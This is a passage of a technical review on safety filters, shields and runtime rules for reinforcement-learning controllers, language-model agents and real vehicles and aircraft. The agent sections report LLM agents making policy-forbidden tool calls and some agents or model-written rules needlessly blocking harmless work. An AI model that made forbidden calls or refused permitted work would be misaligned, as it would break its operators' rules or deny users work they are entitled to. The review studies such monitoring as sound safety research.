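The experiment also tested recording the filter's correction in place of the learner's own proposal. Agents trained this way with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, almost never docked. In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum for 200 steps, they succeeded with the filter on but lasted only 65 steps on average without it. SAC, an off-policy algorithm, learned the pendulum task well from the same kind of record. SAC agents docked in at most about 11% of runs under any training method, so their docking success rates are weak evidence about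 dependence on the filter.

Penalising violations without a filter was consistently among the best methods. For training that has to be safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty. They criticise earlier comparisons, some of which gave the filtered agents easier starting positions or tuned only the new method. When they corrected such inconsistencies, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

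### Snake and the limits of penalties

The two-player Snake experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, also from 2022, show that even a large penalty may not teach a policy to be safe. Their reward encouraged the agent to win by cutting off its opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. After training with deep Q-learning, each policy played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it:

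| Trained with | Wins with the shield on | Wins with the shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield only | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield and penalty | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive shield and penalty | 925 | 741 |

The strict shield blocked actions with more than a 1% risk of a collision, and the permissive one blocked those with more than a 50% risk. The penalty was 100 points for every blocked action, the same as for losing the game.

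When tested without the shield, the policy trained without one performed best. Adding penalties to shielded training closed less than half of the gap between that policy and the one trained with a shield alone. The pattern was similar for a second agent, which earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent. Training it without a shield also produced the safest policy for unshielded play, though training with the strict shield and a penalty led to far fewer collisions than training with a shield alone.

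Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties helped less because they come too early. An agent trained without a shield loses points when it crashes. The shield's penalty applies to a choice that might lead to a crash several steps later, and the agent never learns the connection.

The penalty's fixed size may also contribute. If an agent loses 100 points in a crash, an action with a 2% crash risk loses it 2 points on average. The strict shield deducts the full 100 for that action, as it would for a certain crash. The policy therefore learns which actions the shield blocks, but little about which of them are worse. In *CBF-RL*, by contrast, the penalty grows with the violation. The shielded agents also never experience what follows a blocked action, so they get no practice at recovering from a dangerous position.

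With the shield on, the policies won between 906 and 925 games. The policy that had trained without a shield won 913, so these games show no harm from failing to anticipate it. In 100 games with the shield on, however, a simpler learner won 96 after shielded training and 54 after unshielded training. This learner observed only the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn which positions were dangerous. During training, the shield prevented collisions that would otherwise have disrupted its learning about apples.

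### Larger penalties for a quadrotor

*Safety Filtering While Training* shows most clearly how large a penalty needs to be, as it varies the penalty over a factor of 1,000. A simulated quadrotor follows a figure-eight path and earns up to 250 points for staying close to it. The permitted area is 5% smaller than the path, so following the path exactly would take the quadrotor out of bounds. A predictive safety filter corrects the policy's commands, and the penalty is the squared size of the correction times a weight.

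The researchers trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting positions. "Abruptness" measures how quickly the commands change, and the last column gives the share of training steps that broke a constraint.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness with filter | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
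| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight of 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight of 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Policies trained without a filter lost return when the researchers added one, partly because the filter stopped them from leaving the permitted area. Training with the filter recovered some of that loss, but training with a simple penalty for violations and no filter recovered most of it too. The best policies of each kind differed by 3.8 points, while results varied by about 14 points across seeds and starting positions.

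At a correction weight of 1, the policy had the highest return with the filter but was almost useless without it. At a weight of 10, removing the filter left the average return unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50, so some flights probably went badly wrong.

A policy can also be unsafe even if its return doesn't change. Every version violated the constraints when tested without the filter, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. A researcher who measured dependence only by return would conclude that a penalty weight of 10 had solved the problem.

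Training with the filter took fewer steps. Versions that also used safe starting positions passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so much of this advantage disappears in a fast simulator. Fewer steps matter more on real hardware, where each step takes time and a crash can destroy the robot.

The researchers also flew a real quadrotor with policies trained in a more realistic simulator, always with the filter on. Out of a maximum of 375 points, the policy from ordinary training scored 263.5, the one trained with a violation penalty scored 311.7, and the one from filtered training with a correction weight of 1 scored 316.1. During training, violations occurred in 47.7% of steps with ordinary training, 14.3% with the violation penalty, and 6.3% with filtered training. However, the commands from the filtered-training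 policy changed about 39% more abruptly than those from the policy trained with the violation penalty.

### Removing the filter and the penalty together

More recently, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning When to Act* that removing the filter makes results worse, but their experiment's design does not measure dependence on the filter. They trained policies to choose both a control command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals require less communication but leave the system uncorrected for longer. The filter predicts the next state and, if it looks unsafe, substitutes a backup command with the shortest interval.

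When the researchers removed the filter and its penalty together, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor moving in a plane. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed much further from their targets. For a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, the interval hardly changed, but the craft tilted about twice as much.

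These results show that the filter and penalty are useful together. Measuring dependence on the filter would require training with both and removing only the filter during testing.

How often the filter intervenes gives some indirect evidence of how much a policy depends on it. Policies trained with SAC never triggered the filter in the standard tests, so switching it off would have changed nothing in those runs. The filter may still matter in new conditions. A cart policy trained with another algorithm triggered it on only 0.04% of steps in normal tests, but on about 14% when the researchers made the cart and pole 30% lighter.

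Haroon and colleagues also replaced the filter with a penalty whose weight adjusts during training, as in the Lagrangian method. On the three simpler systems, the penalty produced intervals 21% to 52% shorter than the filter did, with hard safety violation rates as high as 35% on the quadrotor. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, it matched the filtered method with no violations. They used three random seeds for the main comparisons on the simpler systems.

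### Several robots at once

The combination of filter and penalty in *CBF-RL* works much less well when several robots share a space. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, simulated robots that start on a circle and all have to cross to the opposite side. They had reason to remove the filter after training because a joint filter needs every robot's state and proposed action, and is slow to compute. For 20 robots it takes 16.9 ms, a third of the time between commands, while a learned policy takes 0.6 ms per robot.

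In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, policies trained with only a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. All the robots still reached their goals, so a test that counted only arrivals would not have revealed the collisions.

Gadipudi and colleagues then added the penalties from *CBF-RL*, using SAC instead of the original PPO. With one robot, this worked nearly as well as their own method. With three robots that had to accelerate and brake, the robots collided in 23% to 67% of episodes. With four obstacles, only about 12% of robots reached their goals. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for approaching any obstacle or robot, because a robot can't move through a crowd without approaching something.

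They identify two reasons why policies fail without the filter. One is the familiar problem that unsafe proposals get credit for the filter's corrections. To avoid this, they used *implicit Q-learning*, which learns only from actions the robots executed. This reduced the collision rate from 98.3% to 8.0%.

The other reason is that the policy has no data on near-collisions, because the filter prevents them. The researchers therefore generated artificial states in which robots were close to each other or to obstacles and moving towards them. They ran the filter on each state and trained the policy to imitate the resulting actions. Training stays safe because no robot has to enter these states.

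With this process, called *distillation*, collisions in this setting fell to zero. When the researchers ran the same policies with 16 robots, collisions occurred in every episode without distillation and in 7% of episodes with the full method.

For robots whose velocity the policy sets directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small errors don't build up. Let ν be the amount by which the policy exceeds the filter's permitted approach speed, and h the distance from the edge of the safe set, negative outside it. After a time step Δt,

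h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h − Δt · ν

If ν never exceeds a fixed limit and the robot starts inside the safe set, h cannot fall below minus that limit divided by α. With α = 2 per second and a safety margin of 10 cm, a robot can exceed the allowed approach speed by up to 0.2 m/s without touching the obstacle, however long the error lasts.

Designers can use this to assess from the size of a policy's errors how safe it would be without a filter. It is difficult, however, to know those errors in advance for every state the robot will reach. The related bound on the probability of a collision holds only if the artificial training states represent the ones the robots will meet. For robots with realistic acceleration, the researchers rely on tests.

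Policies that used only nearby information had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew three or five small quadrotors without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

### When the test without a filter matters

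Removing the filter is a useful test if the system might have to run without it. Both the humanoid and the group of robots were meant to run without a filter, in the humanoid's case because sensor noise and limited computing power make one hard to run. If the same filter always stays in place and works, as *Turning Safety into Competence* and the theorem of Oh and colleagues assume, depending on it does no harm.

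Most real systems are somewhere between these cases. In the quadrotor results, a correction weight of 1 gives a return of 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it, while a weight of 10 gives 210.7 either way. If the filter is missing on a fraction q of flights, a weight of 1 gives an average return of roughly 214.1 − 182.9q, which is higher than 210.7 as long as q is below about 1.9%.

The threshold is imprecise because the difference between the two filtered returns is small compared with their spread. The threshold also doesn't account for how bad a crash would be. When a filter failure could kill somebody, the heavier penalty may be worth using even if the filter fails only once in a million flights.

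The experiments above either keep the filter working or remove it for the whole test. Real filters can also fail briefly, respond late, or work from a wrong model. A policy that depends heavily on its filter might survive a brief failure on an open road but crash after the same failure near an obstacle. Tests that switch the filter off at random moments would measure the effect of brief failures more directly.

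The experiments also include only hazards that the designers had already described mathematically. The penalty and the filter usually come from the same description, so neither teaches the policy to avoid an obstacle missing from it. A policy can pass the test with the filter off and still be unprepared for such an obstacle.

A shared fault can cause the same problem even when the description is complete. If a blocked camera hides an obstacle from both the filter and the policy, even a policy that learned to brake by itself will not brake for that obstacle.

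## Runtime rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of network used in chatbots, to plan in text and act by calling tools. The model receives the user's request, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a request to cancel a booking. The surrounding program runs the call, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next step, until the model outputs that the task is finished.

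A trigger-time rule applies after the model proposes an action by writing a call and before the program executes it. Language models have two advantages here over the learned policies in earlier sections. A designer can add a sentence about the rule to the model's instructions instead of retraining the model. And when the rule blocks a call, the program usually returns a message that the model can use to plan its next step.

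The message can still come too late. Suppose a customer wants to move a trip by a week. The agent irreversibly cancels the hotel and then tries to change the flight, but a rule blocks the change because the cheap ticket doesn't allow it. An agent that had the rule in its instructions could have checked the ticket before canceling the hotel. If the agent had happened to start with the flight, it would have wasted only one call.

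### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate that the system checks when the trigger occurs, and an enforcement. One of their rules for a household robot is:

- **Trigger:** the robot is about to pour a liquid
- **Predicate:** the target is not on a list of things that may get wet
- **Enforcement:** stop the task

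If a user asks the robot to pour water onto a laptop, it plans to find a mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The rule ends the task only at the fifth step, so the laptop stays dry, but the robot has already carried out four steps of a plan that could never succeed. Instead of ending the task, a rule can require user confirmation, have the model reconsider, or run a preset action.

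Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains. In the first, a coding agent received 750 risky requests and tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In 58 of the others, the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules caught 91% of the attempts.

Without the rules, the robot in a simulated household carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in one category. With them, it carried out none in any category, and its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third test used eight driving scenarios in which a car had broken traffic rules or got stuck, and every run with the runtime rules passed. Some driving rules change the planner's settings instead of replacing its action, so the planner takes the constraint into account, but only after the rule is triggered. For example, when the vehicle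 ahead is less than 10 m away, one rule sets the distances that the planner must keep for following, yielding and overtaking.

Checking a rule took less than 3 ms on average, while a whole task took roughly 10 to 25 seconds. Writing good rules is harder. One rule written by OpenAI's o1 model banned all pouring, even for watering plants, and another of its rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 m.

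### Predicting violations from past behaviour

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, written with Poskitt and Sun, object that rules like these respond only when a violation is imminent or has already happened. Their example is a robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Every step of an errand elsewhere looks harmless until the time runs out. Their system, originally called Pro2Guard, tries to detect the danger earlier:

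1. It logs the agent's behaviour and reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on. Each combination of answers is one symbolic state.
2. It counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a *Markov chain*, which is like an MDP without actions or rewards.
3. While the agent works, it computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the present one.
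4. It intervenes if this probability is above a limit. The researchers express the limit as a threshold θ on the probability of staying safe, so θ = 0.9 tolerates a risk of 10%.

Suppose a monitor checks the robot at regular intervals while the stove is on, and records one of three states: in the kitchen (K), away (A), or away for too long (U). The logs contain 88 transitions from K, of which 80 stayed in K and 8 led to A. They also contain 8 from A, of which 7 led back to K and 1 to U. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that an event missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero. The probability of leaving the kitchen is then (8 + 1) / (88 + 2) = 0.1, and the probability of going from A to U is (1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.2.

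Let r(K, n) and r(A, n) be the probabilities of reaching U within n moves. They satisfy

r(K, n) = 0.9 · r(K, n − 1) + 0.1 · r(A, n − 1)

r(A, n) = 0.8 · r(K, n − 1) + 0.2

| Moves left | Risk in the kitchen | Risk when away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 21.6% |

With three moves left and θ = 0.9, the monitor ignores the robot in the kitchen and intervenes as soon as it leaves. A rule that checks only for U would wait until the robot had been away too long. With θ = 0.7, the monitor tolerates a 30% risk, so it gives no early warning either. (ProbGuard normally sets no limit on the number of moves, but without one this small chain would be certain to reach U eventually.)

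The probabilistic shields described earlier assume that the system will act as safely as possible from now on, whereas ProbGuard assumes that the agent will behave as it did in the logs. ProbGuard can therefore warn about a robot that could easily return to the kitchen but often doesn't. However, the accuracy of its estimates depends on the logs. If one more of the eight trips had ended in U, the 20% estimate would have been 30%. Wang and Wei used 30 logs per task, but they calculate that guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the household estimates are within 10 percentage points of the true values could take from 530 to about 100,000 logs.

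### How much earlier, and at what cost

The 2026 version of the ProbGuard paper includes driving-simulator tests on seven scenarios that end in a collision or a traffic violation. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. At θ = 0.3, the warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with a median of 6.22 seconds, and there were no false alarms in safe scenarios. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, which makes that setting unusable in practice.

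In the household tests, ProbGuard either stopped the task or added a warning to the model's prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the predicted risk, and leaves the response to the model.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
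| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the model at θ = 0.9 was safer than stopping it at θ = 0.5, and the agent completed more tasks. An early warning is more useful to a planner that can still change its plan. Stopping the model at θ = 0.9 prevented most of the remaining unsafe outcomes, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten.

Computing a probability from scratch took about 430 ms per decision in the household tests. With results computed in advance, each decision took less than 50 ms, even with 32 states. Decisions in the driving tests took about 100 ms. ProbGuard also used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than AgentSpec. But the household results include no run with AgentSpec's rules, so they don't show whether predicting a violation leads to better outcomes than a well-written reactive rule.

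Other systems use a language model to predict the consequences of an action. *SafePred* (2026) reports that such predictions consistently made computer-using agents safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results with four models. When the predictions were only advice, adherence to the rules in digital office work rose for two models and fell for two. When the system blocked actions with bad predicted consequences, adherence rose for all four. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it rose from 64.4 to 74.5 out of 100, while task completion fell from 85.7 to 77.3. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens as working without predictions. In household tasks, blocking raised the share completed with confirmed safety for only one of the four models.

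Some of the safety gains remained even after Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions. The agents may have become more careful because they received a warning, regardless of its content.

### The same rule blocked, stated or trained in

A designer can block forbidden calls, state the rule in the agent's instructions, or train the agent to follow it. Stating the rule makes a large difference by itself. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 that had no information about the policy carried out forbidden calls in over 98% of test episodes designed to provoke them. With the policy in its instructions, it did so in about 15%.

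Much of the evidence on blocking comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The agent's instructions include this policy, so these studies compare stating a rule with both stating and enforcing it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four simple checks on the airline tasks, where some tools carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. One check, for example, tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. With the checks, GPT-4o mini, a small older model, completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on tasks where a check blocked a request, while the change on the other tasks was small and could be due to chance. GPT-5.2, a newer model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers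 didn't repeat that test.

Blocking helped here because a forbidden change ruins the task. Without the checks, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state with no error message, so the agent had no sign that anything had gone wrong.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured violations directly. Among the calls that changed an airline booking, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) once their system blocked violations. The number of permitted calls hardly changed (119 before, 113 after). In the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and permitted calls rose from 423 to 542, which suggests that the agents replaced some forbidden calls with permitted ones. Task success rose or held steady. The airline effect is smaller under a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation, which puts the original violation rate at 36.8%.

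Blocking doesn't always help agents complete their tasks. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without enforcement and 68.9% with a block that gave no reason, a statistically significant fall. When the block also returned the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without enforcement. The models made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs without enforcement, and none with it. Blocking may have helped so much less than in Reddy and colleagues' tests because forbidden changes ruined few tasks even without blocking.

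In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents without enforcement broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the test. With enforcement, they broke none of these rules and did at least as well on their tasks, though several of the improvements were not statistically significant.

There is less evidence on training models to follow rules. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same rules about the order and content of tool calls to score agents, block their calls and train a small model. Training raised the model's compliance score from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. It also cut the average number of tool calls from 50.5 to 9.1. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules, because the training also rewarded correct answers and similarity to a reference solution. Blocking was tested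 on seven other models, so the results don't show whether training or blocking works better.

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) found that training agents on examples of correct conduct needed a lot of data and worked much less well as policies became more complex. Its proposed method sorts a policy into facts, required behaviour and conditional rules, and generates separate training material for each.

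Three comparisons still seem to be missing from the published work:

- Nobody has blocked the same calls by the same agent with and without the rule in its instructions, and measured both violations and completed tasks. This would show what failing to anticipate a rule costs a language-model agent.
- Nobody has compared blocking, stating and training in the same rule on a single model. A full test would also remove the block after training, to measure dependence.
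- Nobody has compared an early warning with a reactive block on the same tasks and rules, with both safety and completion as outcomes.

### What the agent does after a block

A clear refusal gives an agent useful information. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks in which some tools stop working, found that performance fell especially sharply when tools failed silently. An agent can look for another route after an error, but it may build the rest of its plan on a wrong result that looks plausible.

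Agents often waste this information by repeating the blocked call. Sankar and colleagues counted what their five models did after a refusal:

| | Refusal only | Refusal with the rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Some refused actions should never go ahead, so a low recovery rate is not always a failure. But the explanation clearly helped when the agent could still meet the requirement, for instance by asking the customer to confirm. In one run, an agent tried to request payment of a telecom bill that wasn't overdue. After the refusal, it requested payment of the overdue one and completed the task.

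Software can sometimes find the correction. Sankar and colleagues took 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call and searched for a permitted alternative close to the original. They found one in 88 cases, usually within a few milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, but in 22 cases the agent made the same change on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. These agents may have been doing better overall, so sending the corrections to every agent might help less than this difference suggests.

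The agent also has to remember the refusal long enough to plan around it. *EMHO* (2026) describes simulated robots that kept trying moves around the same obstacle without getting past it. The researchers changed the software to record which actions and directions had failed and to give the planner that record each time it replanned. The robots then found detours. The block had become an internalised constraint for the rest of the task, much as if someone had stated it at the start.

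Other agents give up too easily. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers examined 300 runs by coding agents with safety rules. The rules made 129 runs safer, and in 100 of these the agent still finished all the harmless work. In 55 of the 300 runs, however, the agent failed to finish harmless work that it could have completed.

Systems that end the whole task at the first sign of danger make this loss unavoidable. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks when stopped this way, but as many or more when given feedback instead. Elkoussy and Perez compared a version that ends the run after repeated violations with one that blocks a call with a warning but allows it if the agent insists. Six of their seven models complied better with the warning. They add that stopping halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm, as it would for the customer whose hotel is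 already cancelled.

Many designs therefore give the agent a limited number of attempts. In *OSGuard* (2026), the agent receives a short explanation and proposes a new action from the same state, up to a fixed number of times. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds a final step that permanently blocks the call and alerts a person. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) asks the agent to decide whether the request itself is harmful and should be refused, or whether a different call would serve the user safely. Revising a plan doesn't seem to lead agents from one unsafe call to another, at least in the 31 revisions that *RAIL Guard* (2026) recorded.

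Replanning doesn't help if the rule itself is faulty. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn an airline's policy into rules, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules for structural faults before any agent used them. It also tested finished rules against earlier runs and found one that would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

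## Vehicles and aircraft in service

The evidence on vehicles and aircraft in service comes from investigators' reports, recall filings and operators' own counts, because researchers cannot rerun a real crash with and without a rule as they can a simulation. In each case, it matters whether the planner had a model of the rule, when the rule was triggered, and whether a safe action was still available by then. The records often omit at least one of these facts.

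### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on F-16 fighter jets that takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The planner is the pilot, so the design resembles Simplex with a person in place of the complex controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, this planner can fail when hard manoeuvres make the pilot faint or lose their sense of direction, or when the pilot concentrates on a target for too long in combat.

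Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so a ground-collision avoidance system that activated with a generous margin would keep interrupting them. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, the system must prevent ground collisions automatically but activate only when necessary. The right moment to activate depends on how much height the aircraft would lose while recovering.

Suppose a jet dives at 250 m/s, at 30° below the horizontal, and can curve its path upwards with an acceleration of 40 m/s². It pulls up along an arc with a radius of 250²/40, or about 1,560 m, and loses 1,560 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 m, before it is level. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 m. A last-moment rule would therefore trigger about 335 m above flat ground, less than 3 seconds before impact. In a 15° dive, 120 m would be enough, so a fixed trigger height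 would be too low for steep dives or needlessly high for shallow ones.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's later count is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a trainee who lost consciousness during a manoeuvre, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system took over and rolled the aircraft upright. This is a clear save because an unconscious pilot can't pull up. A distracted pilot might have recovered alone, but the system triggers so late that there is little time left to do so, which makes the count more credible.

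These saves show that a rule can activate very late and still leave a safe action, provided its designers have worked out how much room that action needs. They aren't evidence that planners fail to anticipate such rules, because a pilot who has fainted isn't planning at all.

The system also has limits:

- It protects only against the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes a separate system for collisions with other aircraft, and a third that combines the two.
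- The pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes.
- It helps only aircraft that have it. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in late 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to install it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. This is a claim about capability, and checking it against experience would require counting the equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. The number of saves also doesn't show whether pilots have come to depend on the system. If they flew lower because they trusted it, the number might go up.

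### The emergency rule in the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

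Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it first suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The supervisor could also take over during that second. If the danger remained, the system braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the system sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

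| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly, and the system never predicts that she will enter its path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system plans to steer around an object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
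| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends, the alarm sounds, and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The supervisor takes the wheel |

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². A rough calculation shows what different responses at that moment could have achieved:

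| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within both of Uber's limits | About 35 mph |
| Brake at once, but build up braking four times as fast | About 23 mph |
| Full 7 m/s² instantly | About 17 mph |
| Full 9 m/s² instantly | Stops less than 2 m short |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that was left. Even with full braking power, the car could barely have stopped, because it covered 2 m in about a tenth of a second.

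But the car didn't have to stop completely to avoid the woman, since she was moving out of its path. Volvo simulated how its own emergency brake would have responded to 20 variations of her movement. The brake engaged 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace.

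Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off when Uber's self-driving test car crashed, because Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the car had no way to choose between braking commands from the two systems. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

### The prediction error before the emergency

In a separate fault, the system failed to predict the woman's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it often treated her as stationary. It also wasn't designed to account for the possibility that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk.

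Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that corrected these faults. The new software recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before. A car travelling at 20 m/s and 80 m away can stop in time by braking steadily at 2.5 m/s², so the emergency rule would never have applied.

Failure to anticipate the one-second braking delay does not fully explain the crash. The planner did not predict a need for emergency braking until 1.2 seconds before impact, so even a perfect model of the delay would not have made it brake for the pedestrian. Such a model could still have made it more cautious, since allowing for a second without braking favors slowing down near any object the system can't identify. The NTSB's account of the system's motion planning mentions no such allowance.

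Uber relied mainly on the supervisor in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. For most of the last 6 seconds, she had been looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about 2 seconds before impact. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people come to depend on an automated system.

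After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the system brake even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's own braking system switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

### Waymo and closed freeways

If a road closure is on a driverless car's map, the route planner can avoid it before the trip starts. Otherwise, the car has to recognise signs and cones when it arrives, and the closure becomes a constraint on its route only at that point.

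Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, records Waymo's first recall over closures. In six events in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) described the car speeding past construction trucks with police in pursuit.

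The NHTSA filing attributes these events to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." Fixing the first fault means changing how the car weighs a closure it has recognised against other hazards. A car that doesn't recognise the closure never triggers the rule, so it needs better perception or a better map. The filing doesn't break down the events by cause.

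It also doesn't explain how closures enter route planning, or whether the Phoenix closures were on the cars' maps. Road authorities had planned those closures in advance, so the planner could in principle have avoided them. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, suggests that Waymo's April measures might, for example, have involved avoiding mapped construction zones. He notes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that seven more events followed in May.

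Waymo's remedy included new software that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Operational changes helped identify planned closures beforehand and let remote staff assist a car that had entered one. All 3,871 vehicles had the software by the end of June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that public freeway rides began to return in late July.

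Waymo cars continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

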